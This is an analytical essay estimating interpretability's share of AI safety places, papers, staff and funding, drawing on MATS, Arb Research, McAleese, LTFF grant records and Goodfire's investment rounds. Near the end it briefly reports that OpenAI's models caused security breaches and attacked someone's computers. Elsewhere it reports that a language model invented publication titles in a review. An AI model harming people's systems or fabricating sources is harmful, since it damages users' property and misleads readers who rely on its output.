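A field can have many applicants per place with almost any share of a programme's places. Suppose a programme has 60 places, 20 of them in interpretability, and that 400 people apply for those 20 while 200 apply for the other 40. Interpretability has 20 applicants per place, compared with five elsewhere, but only a third of the places. The organisers respond to the demand by finding more interpretability mentors and converting 20 of the other places to interpretability. If the same people apply again, interpretability's applicants per place fall from 20 to ten, while its share of places rises to two-thirds.

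| | Interpretability places | Applicants per interpretability place | Interpretability's share of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 of 60 | 20 | 33% |
| After | 40 of 60 | 10 | 67% |

In this example, reducing oversubscription makes overrepresentation worse, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A programme that cuts its interpretability places reduces overrepresentation but makes oversubscription worse. MATS was moving in that direction when it planned the summer of 2024, and it said that interpretability still attracted the most interest from applicants. Segerie objected both to the share of beginners in the field and to the rejections that demoralised them, but a programme of fixed size can't fix both by changing the number of interpretability places unless fewer people also want them.

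### How mentors shaped the mix

MATS chooses its mentors first and then admits scholars to suit them. An applicant equally happy with interpretability or AI control will therefore end up in whichever has an opening. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS couldn't afford to give its mentors as many scholars as they wanted, so its executives allocated places by how much they expected one more scholar to achieve with each mentor. An experienced mentor might get a fourth scholar before a less experienced one got any.

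One popular mentor can change the figures greatly under this system. Nanda had ten scholars that winter. If all ten worked on interpretability, he supervised more than a third of the 28 or so who did. If he had taken the winter off and nobody had filled his places, interpretability's share would have fallen from 44 to about 34 per cent, even with every other scholar doing the same work. That drop is as large as the one MATS later planned for the summer.

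MATS had trouble finding mentors in other subjects. It asked seven researchers in AI governance or strategy to take part in the summer of 2023, and only one was interested. It tried again in the winter with little success, then approached 25 people about the next two cohorts and heard from seven more who were willing to consider it. Governance isn't technical research, so more governance mentors wouldn't have changed Segerie's comparison. But MATS wanted a different mix and couldn't immediately get one, which is a reason not to treat its cohorts as a record of what newcomers preferred.

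MATS thought that governance fellowships had already attracted many of the people it was asking. Its figures don't include newcomers who entered through those fellowships. Interpretability's 44 per cent therefore covers only one mostly technical programme, and interpretability probably drew a smaller share of everyone entering AI safety that winter.

A critic who worked in AI policy replied that MATS had more control over the mix than it admitted. It selected both the mentors and the scholars, so it partly determined each cohort's interests. The ERA fellowship, a comparable programme, had decided that two-thirds of its fellows would work on governance or related technical questions. The critic had a stake, since people in policy want more recruits, but the example is a good one because a programme can have a very different intake if it decides early enough to look for different mentors.

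When MATS considers a mentor, it asks how the choice would affect the rest of the field. It put the number of technical safety researchers at about 500, so a single cohort of 60 was large enough to change what the field worked on. MATS also considers how much the research might reduce catastrophic risk, whether it might open up a new approach, what trusted experts think of it, the mentor's experience, and what the mentor would otherwise be doing.

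Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, had already defended the summer 2023 projects in the comments on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues. Responding to the charge that MATS favoured projects with clear feedback because progress on them was easy to see, he said that MATS was mainly a programme for "prosaic" alignment, which deals with AI systems built by roughly today's methods, so most of its projects ought to be of that kind. He argued that projects that often "touch reality" tended to offer the best chance of reducing catastrophic risk, and that MATS supported more speculative work mainly to explore alternatives in case the usual approaches failed. He added that the summer programme had included many new or neglected subjects, such as the theory of idealised agents.

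Kidd's argument is a sensible defence of experiments over pure theory, but it doesn't justify the share of MATS scholars working on interpretability, because control, evaluations and model organisms also involve experiments on real models. MATS must have chosen between these subjects based on its other criteria and the mentors it could get.

Courses also influence which projects people choose. Someone who has spent several days learning activation patching will find it easier to plan a project that uses it than one that needs unfamiliar methods. Project length matters too. A team with a few days and a small model can look for a circuit and get some kind of result, while a team that wants to train a model to misbehave and then test safeguards against it will usually need more time and computing power. An organiser could therefore raise the number of interpretability projects by shortening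 the time allowed, without making anyone more interested in the subject.

### Why beginners liked it

The supply of mentors and courses doesn't fully explain why newcomers chose interpretability. It attracted the most interest both from the 1,331 people who applied for the two MATS cohorts after the winter of 2023–24 and from the 54 who offered to mentor them. Segerie said that when he started out, he had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondered how he could reuse it, and went into interpretability without asking many questions. Many other newcomers had similar training, and few other safety subjects let them use it so quickly.

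One person who replied to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argued that interpretability gives researchers fast feedback, has settled methods and is easy to enter from machine learning, whereas someone working on conceptual questions about AI may never feel sure what problem they're trying to solve. People rarely do good research when they aren't excited by it or can't tell whether they're making progress. On this view, the qualities that attracted researchers to the field also made them more productive, and moving them to a less attractive subject would lose some of that productivity.

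Another commenter, who wasn't a great fan of interpretability, thought that most people did it because it was cool and fun. The commenter doubted that the junior researchers would otherwise have done more useful safety work, and thought they would probably have left AI safety altogether. The ARENA organiser gave their own choice of interpretability over a career in finance as an example. Nanda later also said that interpretability attracted people who wouldn't otherwise have joined AI safety.

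Interpretability attracted newcomers partly because they could start with few resources. Segerie himself suggested that Google DeepMind could leave the field to people outside the big companies, because it needed little computing power or prestige, and use its own reputation for research that would help governments and companies coordinate. His point about computing power applied more to circuits in small models than to the very large sparse autoencoders that Nanda's team later trained. But beginners could learn the methods on small models and check later whether the results held for larger ones.

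Established researchers also encouraged newcomers. Nanda had written *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, so a student who had finished the tutorials didn't need to think of a research question. Redwood Research ran two introductory training programmes. One commenter thought that such efforts influenced newcomers' choices more than the relative promise of the research did. The commenter knew several promising university students who had put a lot of time into mechanistic interpretability, largely because they trusted the judgement of these organisations and of people like Nanda. The commenter thought this was bad for original thinking. One person's acquaintances don't show how common this was, but the safety community was small, and a list of 200 problems by a well-known researcher would have reached a large part of it.

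The hope of a job probably played a part as well. Before a careers fair that winter, 23 MATS scholars named the organisations they most wanted to meet. The top three, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all had interpretability teams. The critic from AI policy suspected that people wanted to join these companies because of the research, and also chose the research because they wanted to join the companies. The survey results can't be used to separate these two motives, and they include scholars in other subjects.

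Some people thought beginners had little choice. One commenter claimed that interpretability was almost the only thing junior researchers could do productively, and that even if it turned out to be useless for safety, it would give them endless puzzles to practise on. Segerie disagreed. He had seen plenty of young researchers make no progress in it, and he counted only one of about a dozen MATS groups as interpretability. He also said that writing code wasn't the same as being productive. His objection is partly fair, but MATS provides mentors, and most beginners have to find something they can do without one.

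Ngo's explanation was kinder to the newcomers. He thought that so many people worked on interpretability mainly because they couldn't see alternatives that looked as promising, and that clear written arguments for other research would be the best way to change the balance. Segerie replied that his essay had a whole list of alternatives, which ranged from benchmarks for dangerous capabilities to technical work on regulation. But he had said at the top of the list that he wouldn't argue for them at much length, and Ngo told him that he had mostly asserted their value. A student persuaded by the essay would still have had to work out which alternative was worth doing and where to begin, while Nanda's readers had 200 interpretability problems to choose from.

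## Its share of safety papers and researchers

Interpretability made up roughly a fifth to a quarter of technical AI safety work between 2022 and 2025, according to published counts. MATS reported about twice that share, 44 per cent, among its scholars in winter 2023–24, although the counts cover different people and define interpretability differently.

Three counts are detailed enough to check. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts the safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by subject. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists the organisations that work on AI safety and estimates how many people do so at each. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series, lists recent publications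 for about 70 lines of research and often estimates how many people work on each.

| | Period | What they counted | What they treated as interpretability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | January 2022 to July 2024 | Safety papers from three companies | Tools that turn a model's weights into concepts people can understand | 19 of 80 papers (24%) |
| McAleese | 2025 | Technical safety staff, as full-time equivalents | All safety staff at organisations he labelled "Interpretability" | 122 of 604 (20%) |
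| Arb Research | December 2024 to November 2025 | Papers and posts on technical safety | Everything under the heading "White-box safety" | Up to 202 of about 800 (25%) |

Only Delaney and colleagues calculated a share themselves. The other two shares come from adding up McAleese's table and Arb Research's lists. The three shares are close partly by luck, since a different decision about what to include could move any of them by several percentage points.

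### Papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues wanted funders to know what the leading companies were already researching, so that funders wouldn't pay to duplicate it. They included a paper if one of the companies had published it on its website or the first author listed the company as an affiliation. They checked the websites by hand and searched a preprint server for titles containing safety-related terms. They put each paper in only one category, even if it fitted several.

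Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about mechanistic interpretability, ten about robustness (keeping models reliable on unusual inputs) and nine about safety evaluations. The other seven categories had at most three each. Among Nanda's examples of newer areas, model organisms had one paper and AI control had none. This fits his view that interpretability had a head start, but the count stopped in July 2024. Arb Research lists 22 publications on control for the year to November 2025, including work from Anthropic.

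Human feedback, the largest category, includes the standard method of training chatbots to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed this method as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more useful, so companies would have paid for much of this research anyway. Without that category, interpretability's share rises to 19 of 49 papers, or 39 per cent. A critic who counts only research that companies do mainly for safety would get a figure closer to this one.

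Anthropic published most of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues credit it with 12, and suggest that its values and history may explain this better than incentives common to all three companies. In that passage they give the total as 17 rather than 19, probably because the figure is left over from an earlier version of their paper, which missed some papers because of faulty code. The 12 may be out of date too. Google DeepMind and OpenAI therefore published only about five to seven interpretability papers between them in 31 months. The 24 per cent mostly reflects how Anthropic used its researchers and isn't good evidence that the whole industry had crowded into the subject.

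The inclusion rules probably excluded some interpretability work. For example, a paper led by a MATS scholar supervised by Nanda would be missing if the scholar listed no company as an affiliation and Google DeepMind had not put the paper on its website. Each paper also went into only one category, so a paper that used linear probes to catch a model lying could have gone under interpretability or under "honest AI", which had three papers. If all three were counted as interpretability, its share would be 28 per cent.

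### Estimates of staff

McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he called an "intuitive guess" at the number of full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one). He estimated that 604 people worked in technical safety in 2025. Of these, 122 were at ten organisations he labelled "Interpretability". The largest were Anthropic (40), the start-up Goodfire (29), Transluce (15) and David Bau's research group (12).

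Each organisation has only one label, which works badly for the big companies. Anthropic is counted under interpretability, but Arb Research names thirteen safety teams there and only one of them is called interpretability. Others work on control, evaluations or Claude's character. McAleese put all 30 of Google DeepMind's safety researchers under "miscellaneous", including Nanda's interpretability team. Leaving out everyone at Anthropic would cut interpretability's share to 14 per cent, while keeping Anthropic and adding everyone at Google DeepMind would raise it to 25 per cent. The true share is very likely between these two figures.

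The same labels undercount AI control researchers. McAleese's list has 11 people at control organisations, ten of them at Redwood Research. Control researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute appear under other headings, so the ratio of 122 to 11 greatly exaggerates the gap.

The clearest sign in the staff figures of a recent rush into interpretability comes from organisations' founding dates. Organisations founded in 2023 had about 136 safety staff by 2025, of whom 100 were at three evaluation organisations (METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute) and only eight were at an interpretability organisation. Organisations founded in 2024 had 83 staff, of whom 57 were at interpretability organisations and none at evaluation ones. This evidence depends heavily on one start-up, Goodfire, which employed half of the 57.

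McAleese probably missed a lot of people. One reader told him that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members, and he accepted that he could be missing staff who work on safety only some of the time. Another reader noticed that his estimates for past years rose with each revision, and suggested that the current total might be 50 to 100 per cent too low. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and changed how he estimated past staff. If the second reader was right, there were 900 to 1,200 technical safety researchers. Interpretability's share would stay the same if a fifth of the missing people worked on it, but nobody knows whether they did.

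The most quoted headcounts in 2025 were informal. Nanda told Wiblin that the field had "fairly recently grown to a couple of hundred people". In his spoken introduction for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin said it had grown from "probably a handful" of people five years earlier to "potentially hundreds". The published summary repeated this claim but dropped "probably" and "potentially". Neither man explained who counted as part of the field. Two hundred people would be a third of McAleese's 604, but Nanda may have counted academics whom McAleese left out. If the true total was 900 to 1,200, two hundred would be 17 to 22 per cent.

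### Estimates by line of research

Arb Research avoids the problem of one label per organisation by estimating how many people work on each line of research, whoever employs them. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and stressed that they weren't specialists in most of the subjects. Their ranges are accordingly wide:

| Line of research | Estimated staff (full-time equivalents) | Publications listed |
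|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders | 50–100 | 44 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| AI control | 5–50 | 22 |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 10–100 | 17 |
| Safeguards added to models in use | 100+ | 6 |

The lowest estimate for reverse engineering is twice the highest for AI control. This is the best published support for Nanda's comparison between the two areas, because it holds wherever the true numbers fall within the ranges. The review's estimates also bear on his narrower complaint that too large a fraction of interpretability researchers were pursuing ambitious reverse engineering. The review lists at least 100 people under that work and at most 60 under pragmatic interpretability, but it puts some pragmatic work under other entries, such as lie detection, so the real gap is probably smaller.

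The ranges can't be added to give a total for interpretability. The fourteen entries under "White-box safety" would total 384 to 934 people, but the compilers allowed the same people to appear in several entries. Pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability", for instance, each have an estimate of 30 to 60 people and name the same ten as examples. The ten include Amodei, who also runs a company.

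The lists of publications have the same problem. One post about uses for deception probes appears under three headings, so the interpretability total of 202 is too high. The review's compilers also gave its overall total as about 800 links in one place and about 700 in another. If the total is 700, interpretability's share is 29 per cent rather than 25.

How broadly one defines the field makes a bigger difference. "White-box safety" includes research that traces a model's behaviour to its training data, and comparisons between neural networks and human learning. Only three entries clearly fit a narrow definition of mechanistic interpretability: reverse engineering, sparse coding and causal abstraction, which tests whether a network's internals match a proposed algorithm. Together they list 80 publications, or about 10 per cent of 800. Someone who thinks a quarter of safety papers is too many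 for mechanistic interpretability may therefore be counting a lot of work that people in the field wouldn't call mechanistic interpretability.

The review's entry on AE Studio also contained errors. A researcher there found that three publications had the right links but invented titles, and that the listed criticism of AE Studio didn't exist. The researcher thought the language models the compilers used to help sort the material had made these up. Invented titles don't change the number of publications, but they show how little checking some entries received. The compilers have since corrected the titles.

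### One field, three denominators

All of these uncertainties matter less than the choice of what to compare the field with. Arb Research lists 14 recent safety publications from Google DeepMind. Judging by their titles, five are about interpretability, or 36 per cent. For technical safety as a whole, the share is at most about 25 per cent. Machine learning is so much larger that interpretability nearly disappears. Suppose, purely for illustration, that machine learning researchers publish 50,000 papers a year:

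| Compared with | Interpretability publications | All publications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's listed safety work | 5 | 14 | 36% |
| All listed technical safety work | Up to 202 | About 800 | Up to 25% |
| All machine learning (invented total) | 202 | 50,000 | 0.4% |

The last share is too low even if the invented total is right, because the 202 publications don't include all interpretability research. Arb Research searched for papers that mentioned "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and for anything by about 120 safety researchers. It also went through blog posts, conference pages and other people's reading lists. It could easily have missed a paper by a university language-processing group that studied a model's neurons without mentioning safety. But even ten times as many interpretability papers would make up only 4 per cent of the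 50,000.

The interpretability organisations' share of AI safety staff also depends on who is counted. McAleese estimated that about 500 people worked on policy, governance and other non-technical safety work in 2025. Including them lowers the share from 20 to 11 per cent. Segerie compared interpretability with other technical research, so the 20 per cent figure is the right one for testing his complaint.

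Even an equal share depends on the number of categories. Delaney and colleagues used eleven, so an equal share would be about 9 per cent, and interpretability had more than twice that. If they had divided human feedback into three categories, an equal share would have fallen to about 8 per cent, and the same papers would have made interpretability look more overrepresented.

### What papers miss

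The number of papers on a subject is an unreliable guide to how many people work on it, because some research is easier to publish. Delaney and colleagues thought mechanistic interpretability might suit universities particularly well, because researchers can improve its methods without the largest models and the results lend themselves to papers. They also considered it relatively harmless to publish. A company that describes its defences against attacks may help the attackers, so more robustness research probably stays private. Companies may also withhold safety findings that would help competitors build better models, or not bother to write up their findings.

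The effect on interpretability's share can be large. Let P be its share of safety papers, and let r be the number of papers its average researcher publishes for every one from the average researcher in other areas of safety. Its share of researchers is then

P / (P + r(1 − P))

The share of researchers implied by the 19 interpretability papers out of 80 depends on how fast people publish. If interpretability researchers publish at the same rate as everyone else, they make up 24 per cent of the researchers. If they publish twice as fast, they make up 13 per cent, and if half as fast, 38 per cent.

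Arb Research's figures suggest that r depends on which areas are compared. Its review lists roughly one publication for every one or two people working on sparse coding. For safeguards on models in use, it lists six publications for more than 100 people, so a count of papers makes interpretability look far bigger than safeguards even if the two employ similar numbers of people. For AI control, it lists 22 publications for at most 50 people. That is at least as many per person as reverse engineering and possibly far more, so fast publication can't easily explain interpretability's lead over control. These rates are rough because the review lists only some of each area's publications.

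Some published safety work never becomes a paper. Arb Research notes that much of the safety work OpenAI publishes now appears in system cards, the long documents that accompany new models. A system card may describe months of testing by many people, but someone counting publications would leave it out or count it as a single item, which is as much as a student's interpretability project could count for.

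Papers also appear long after people choose a field. Someone who took the ARENA course in June 2023 and joined MATS that winter might not publish their research until late 2024, after Delaney and colleagues had stopped counting. The papers from early 2022 come from people who chose the subject in 2021 or earlier. The companies' papers are therefore weak evidence about the beginners who worried Segerie, most of whom didn't work for these companies anyway.

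Newcomers' choices also take time to change the workforce. If a field had 20 per cent of researchers and attracted 44 per cent of newcomers, the rate at MATS, its share would rise to only about 24 per cent after a year. This assumes that the workforce grows by 21 per cent a year, as McAleese estimated, and that nobody leaves.

### Why these counts don't show a trend

These counts don't show whether interpretability's share of the field rose between 2023 and 2025, as the complaints about crowding suggest. Delaney and colleagues gave a single share for the whole period they covered. McAleese published a graph of staff by category for each year, but he assumed that every organisation had always been as big as it was in 2025. His graph therefore includes 40 interpretability researchers at Anthropic in 2021, the year it was founded. When a reader said the total for 2015 looked too high, McAleese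 agreed and gave the example of Google DeepMind, whose current 30 safety researchers he had counted from 2010 onwards.

The yearly reviews are hard to compare because their compilers changed both how they searched and how they divided up the field. The reviews contained about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research estimated that the field grew by around 20 per cent a year, which would have taken 300 links to only 360. Most of the remaining increase probably came from a more thorough search, as the compilers said they had "looked harder". They also replaced the main division between controlling and understanding models with one between black-box and white-box methods, and warned that their categories were specific to that year.

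Comparing the estimates for a single topic across editions can be just as misleading. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated that 10 to 50 people worked on sparse autoencoders, and the next edition estimated that 50 to 100 worked on sparse coding. Between the two editions, Nanda's team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, so the increase may not reflect rapid growth. Over the same year, the estimate for the post-training work that makes models helpful and well behaved went from "1000+" to ">500". It's unlikely that half of those people had left, since nearly every major AI company still needed them.

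## Its share of grants and investment

Interpretability gets money from small grants to individuals, from large philanthropies, from public bodies, and from companies and their investors. A single total for all four would be misleading because the funders have different aims. A charity that turns down an interpretability project can give the money to AI control instead, while an investor who turns down an interpretability start-up will probably buy shares in something unrelated to safety. Only the small grants have public records detailed enough to calculate interpretability's share, and those records cover about a year.

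### Small grants to individuals

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) publishes the amount and purpose of most of its grants. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues listed those it made between May 2023 and the spring of 2024. The fund paid out $5.4 million in 141 grants, of which 128, worth about $4.9 million, are public. Interpretability's share of these depends on how strictly one reads the descriptions:

| What the description mentions | Grants | Amount | Share of public grants | Share of public dollars |
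|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mechanistic interpretability" by name | 13 | $0.54 million | 10% | 11% |
| Any interpretability, or sparse autoencoders and sparse coding | 31 | $1.57 million | 24% | 32% |
| Either of these, or another study of a network's internals | 41 | $1.89 million | 32% | 38% |

Nathaniel Monson received $70,000 to study the methods of mechanistic interpretability for six months and solve one of Nanda's 200 open problems, so his grant counts in every row. Yuxiao Li received $45,000 for independent interpretability research that wasn't described as mechanistic, so that grant counts only from the second row on. Avery Griffin and Lucius Bushnaq each received about $32,000 to work out what it means for a neural network to be modular, or divided into separate working parts. Many people would call that interpretability, but the word isn't in the description, so only the third row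 includes it.

The second rule requires the least guesswork, but it still relies on short descriptions that were mostly written by the applicants. Some descriptions mention interpretability alongside another subject. The rule also misses interpretability work within general training programmes. Apart Research, whose interpretability hackathons had been popular, received $272,800 for research sprints and fellowships, none of which is in the table.

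Interpretability's 32 per cent share of the fund's dollars includes a $275,000 grant to an anonymous recipient to build a platform for interpretability research. Without that grant, the share falls to 28 per cent. The 32 per cent also leaves out 13 grants that the fund kept private. The field's share of everything the fund paid out is between 29 and 39 per cent, depending on how many of those grants were for interpretability.

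About 35 of the public grants clearly went to something other than technical AI safety, including biosecurity, AI policy, YouTube videos and rationality meetups. Excluding them raises interpretability's share to a third of the grants and about 40 per cent of the dollars. These are the right figures for assessing Segerie's complaint, and they are much closer to interpretability's 44 per cent share of scholars' research at MATS than to its share of the safety workforce. This makes sense because the fund supports many of the same newcomers. Five of the 31 grants continued work begun at MATS, and three of the descriptions name Nanda.

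The records show no fall in interpretability's share of grants over the period. Among grants with a listed award date, interpretability accounted for 15 of the 67 made by the end of October 2023 (22 per cent) and 15 of the 55 made afterwards (27 per cent). The numbers are small enough that a few applications could explain the difference, and they do not cover 2025.

### Whether the fund gave interpretability too much

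The Long-Term Future Fund scores each application rather than setting a quota for each subject. It explained in 2023 that one manager investigates an application and scores it from −5 to +5, and that others may add their own scores. It funds applications whose average score is above a threshold, which had usually been between 2.0 and 2.5 but had risen to 2.9 because of a shortage of donations.

Under this system, a subject can receive most of the grants even if the fund doesn't favour it. Suppose 40 people apply for interpretability grants and 15 score above the threshold, while 10 apply for AI control grants and 6 score above it. Interpretability gets 15 of the 21 grants, or 71 per cent, even though a larger share of the control applicants succeeded. Similarly, when a reader asked why the fund made so few policy grants, someone at the fund replied that few people had applied for them.

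A critic who thinks the fund overspent on interpretability can make two main arguments. One is that its managers scored interpretability projects too generously. The other is that nobody applied to do better projects elsewhere, and the fund could have looked for applicants. The share of grants isn't enough to judge either argument. The fund later raised its threshold for mechanistic interpretability, mainly because other funders had arrived, though it called the change mild to moderate.

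When donations are short, each grant displaces another. The fund accepted 19 per cent of all applications, counting those it rejected without a full review, in the period Zhang and colleagues covered. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, had reported 37 per cent for the preceding period. Zhang and colleagues say the fund's threshold for funding peaked around September 2023. A $40,000 stipend for interpretability that autumn probably displaced a stronger alternative than it would have a year earlier.

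The Long-Term Future Fund also published invented examples, blended from real applications, to show donors what more money would buy. In the 2023 examples, with only $1 million for the next six months, the fund would still have paid a one-year stipend of $120,000 for someone with a doctorate in machine learning to develop a new approach to interpretability. It would have funded a $75,000 collaboration on safety evaluations only if it had closer to $5 million. A later set of borderline cases included a $6,000 weekend project to replace the components of a sparse autoencoder with short Python programs. These examples can't be used to count grants, and the 2023 ranking didn't closely match any one manager's views. They do illustrate why a field's average project is a poor guide to its next one. One interpretability proposal was among the fund's better options, while another barely qualified,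 if at all.

Small grants can also lead to much larger spending by others. The fund paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. He and his collaborators used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable directions in language models, and Anthropic published similar work around the same time. Linch Zhang, the report's main author, believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported. He rated both groups' work on sparse autoencoders among the most meaningful safety advances of 2023, but said he wasn't an expert.

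A senior safety researcher who read an earlier draft strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's work was much more valuable because, unlike the independent work, it gave other researchers enough evidence to justify building on it. Zhang found that plausible but not overwhelming, and later said the critic didn't work for Anthropic. The disagreement affects how to judge the grants. If the independent researchers helped prove the method, the fund achieved a lot with very little money. But if Anthropic would have reached the same point without them, the fund mostly paid for training that might have been just as useful in another subject.

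### Large philanthropies and public bodies

In 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for technical safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, according to *A Call for AI Safety Research*, and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. The $40 million is about eight times the total of all the public LTFF grants in the table above, so Open Philanthropy's choices affect the overall distribution of charitable money far more than the LTFF's do.

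Open Philanthropy's (2025) guide for applicants described 21 research areas. The funder didn't want to split the money equally, which would have given each area about $1.9 million. It starred its favourite topics, said that proposals on some others would have to meet a high bar, and advised anyone choosing between topics to avoid the high-bar ones. A starred topic could still have received little money if it attracted few good proposals.

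There is apparently no public breakdown of what the funder then spent on each area. The $40 million was planned spending, so anyone who uses it to estimate interpretability's share has to guess both how much the funder spent in total and how much went to interpretability.

A partial breakdown for 2024 is available second-hand. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, a page on which a language model compares claims with their sources, quotes an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong. The analysis put Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants that year at $28 million, with 68 per cent going to evaluations and benchmarking. If that is right, about $9 million was left for interpretability and all other technical safety work, so the largest funder in AI safety was not giving most of its technical money to interpretability. This result needs checking against the grants themselves.

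The total budget of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is not a useful base for calculating the field's share of grants, because it covers much more than AI. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported more than $1 billion in giving across all causes in 2025. A planned $40 million for technical safety is about 4 per cent of that.

Similar problems affect other philanthropies. Schmidt Sciences has launched a $10 million programme in AI safety science, but that figure doesn't show how much went to interpretability.

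Public money is even harder to trace. Governments pay for interpretability through university grants, doctoral places and the salaries of researchers at bodies such as the British government's AI Security Institute. A public grant for analysing how language models represent grammar may pay for activation patching without mentioning AI safety. A search for safety grants would miss it, while a search for interpretability grants would count it even though nobody had diverted the money from other safety work. No public body appears to publish figures that allow a fair comparison between interpretability and other safety research.

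### Investors and company budgets

Private investment is easier to see, at least when a company announces it. The interpretability start-up Goodfire first raised $7 million. In 2025, less than a year after its founding, it raised another $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic taking part (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In February 2026, it announced a further $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (Goodfire, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*).

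The three rounds add up to $207 million, more than 130 times what LTFF gave to interpretability in the year or so its records cover. But this comparison overstates investors' support for research, because a start-up may spread the money from one round over several years and also has to pay for sales staff, offices and software. The valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, based mostly on the profits they hope it will make, so it doesn't measure spending.

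Larger sums may follow. In November 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had spoken to Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI staff tried to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. The two companies didn't agree on a sale, so the $5 billion was never invested in interpretability and doesn't belong in a total. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report that relayed the story, said Goodfire's managers thought they might do better in the long run by staying independent and selling to several AI developers.

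The same report put Anthropic's investment in Goodfire at $1 million, or 2 per cent of the $50 million round. Amodei had described the investment at the time as a sign of Anthropic's belief that mechanistic interpretability was among the most promising approaches to making AI systems understandable. It may well have reflected that belief, but most of the remaining money came from investment firms.

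Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't publish their research budgets by subject. Headcounts are a poor substitute because computing costs vary so much. For example, 20 interpretability researchers at $500,000 each would cost a company $10 million in salaries. If they studied small models with $2 million of computing, the team would cost $12 million in total. If they trained huge sparse autoencoders with $50 million of computing, it would cost $60 million. A team of the same size working on AI control could cost more or less than either. The companies may well be the field's largest funders, but outsiders can't tell what share of their safety spending goes to interpretability.

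### Why investment says little about charity

Adding investors' money to charitable money can make a field look overfunded even when no charity has changed its plans. Suppose charities spend $40 million a year on technical safety, including $10 million, or 25 per cent, on interpretability. Investors then put another $50 million a year into interpretability. It now receives $60 million of $90 million, or 67 per cent, but AI control has as much as it had before. If interpretability hadn't existed, the investors would probably have put their money into another software company.

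Investment can still change what a charity ought to do. If Goodfire pays for research that a charity would otherwise have funded, the charity can spend its own money on something else. Let C be the charitable money for interpretability, I the investors' money, and s the fraction of investors' money that buys research a charity would have wanted. The field then has the equivalent of

C + sI

to spend on that research. Even a low value of s can matter. If only 5 per cent of Goodfire's $150 million round went to such work, that would be $7.5 million, nearly five times what LTFF gave to interpretability in the period above. A charity that kept interpretability at the same share of its budget after the investment might then be giving it too much, though it had been giving the right amount before.

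The size of s depends on what customers want. Goodfire says it works with Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a research centre for biology. It also reports using interpretability to train a language model to make things up half as often, and to find a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease inside a model trained on biological data. Neither is the kind of project a safety charity would normally fund. The Alzheimer's work may be excellent medical research, but it does little to establish whether a model is deceiving its developers.

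Goodfire also does work much closer to safety. Under the agreement OpenAI announced in November 2026, Goodfire is to send researchers to OpenAI to watch its models' internal activity during training and look for problems that ordinary monitoring misses. A charity could easily have paid for a project like that. However, IT之家 reported that the results would go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with Goodfire publishing some of them over time. A charity would probably have asked for more to be public, so the private work replaces only part of what a grant would have paid for.

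Investors' money can affect other safety research by attracting its staff. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, previously led a research team at Google DeepMind, and the company says other staff left university careers or non-profits they had founded. If one of them would otherwise have worked on AI control, that area has lost a researcher even though its budget hasn't changed. If they would all have done interpretability elsewhere, the investment has mostly moved them between employers. It isn't possible to tell which of these happened from the amount Goodfire raised.

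### Whether commercial use draws the money

People disagree about how much of the enthusiasm for interpretability comes from its commercial value. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, which invested in Goodfire, said the company would help businesses understand and control their AI systems, and Amodei had publicly said he hoped interpretability would help Anthropic win business. On the view that commercial value drives much of the enthusiasm, companies will fund the field themselves, and charities should concentrate on research that nobody can sell.

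Nanda, however, was baffled that Goodfire could raise $50 million without a product, which suggests that investors were paying for a promising team and a popular idea more than for anything customers had found useful. Commercial motives alone also don't easily explain Anthropic's large lead in published papers, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI had as much reason to pursue any profits.

The commercial case had become stronger by 2026. Goodfire had customers and a platform, and OpenAI had considered paying more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. But Goodfire's announcement of the $150 million round did not include revenue or profit figures, so it is better evidence of what investors expected than of what customers were paying. OpenAI's interest came from its safety failures, which were also business problems. Research into why a company's models attacked someone's computers can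 help it both prevent harm and keep its customers, and the company may pay for either reason or both.

This overlap worries some safety funders. LTFF gave $40,000 to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to turn their research on steering into academic papers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the fund's managers liked the research and hoped that publication would make it more rigorous and draw in mainstream machine learning researchers. They also feared that better steering would make AI products easier to sell and so speed up the development of more powerful systems. They recognised the same risk in other safety methods, including training on human feedback. Zhang guessed that the grant had been the right decision, but said the managers often found such cases hard to judge.

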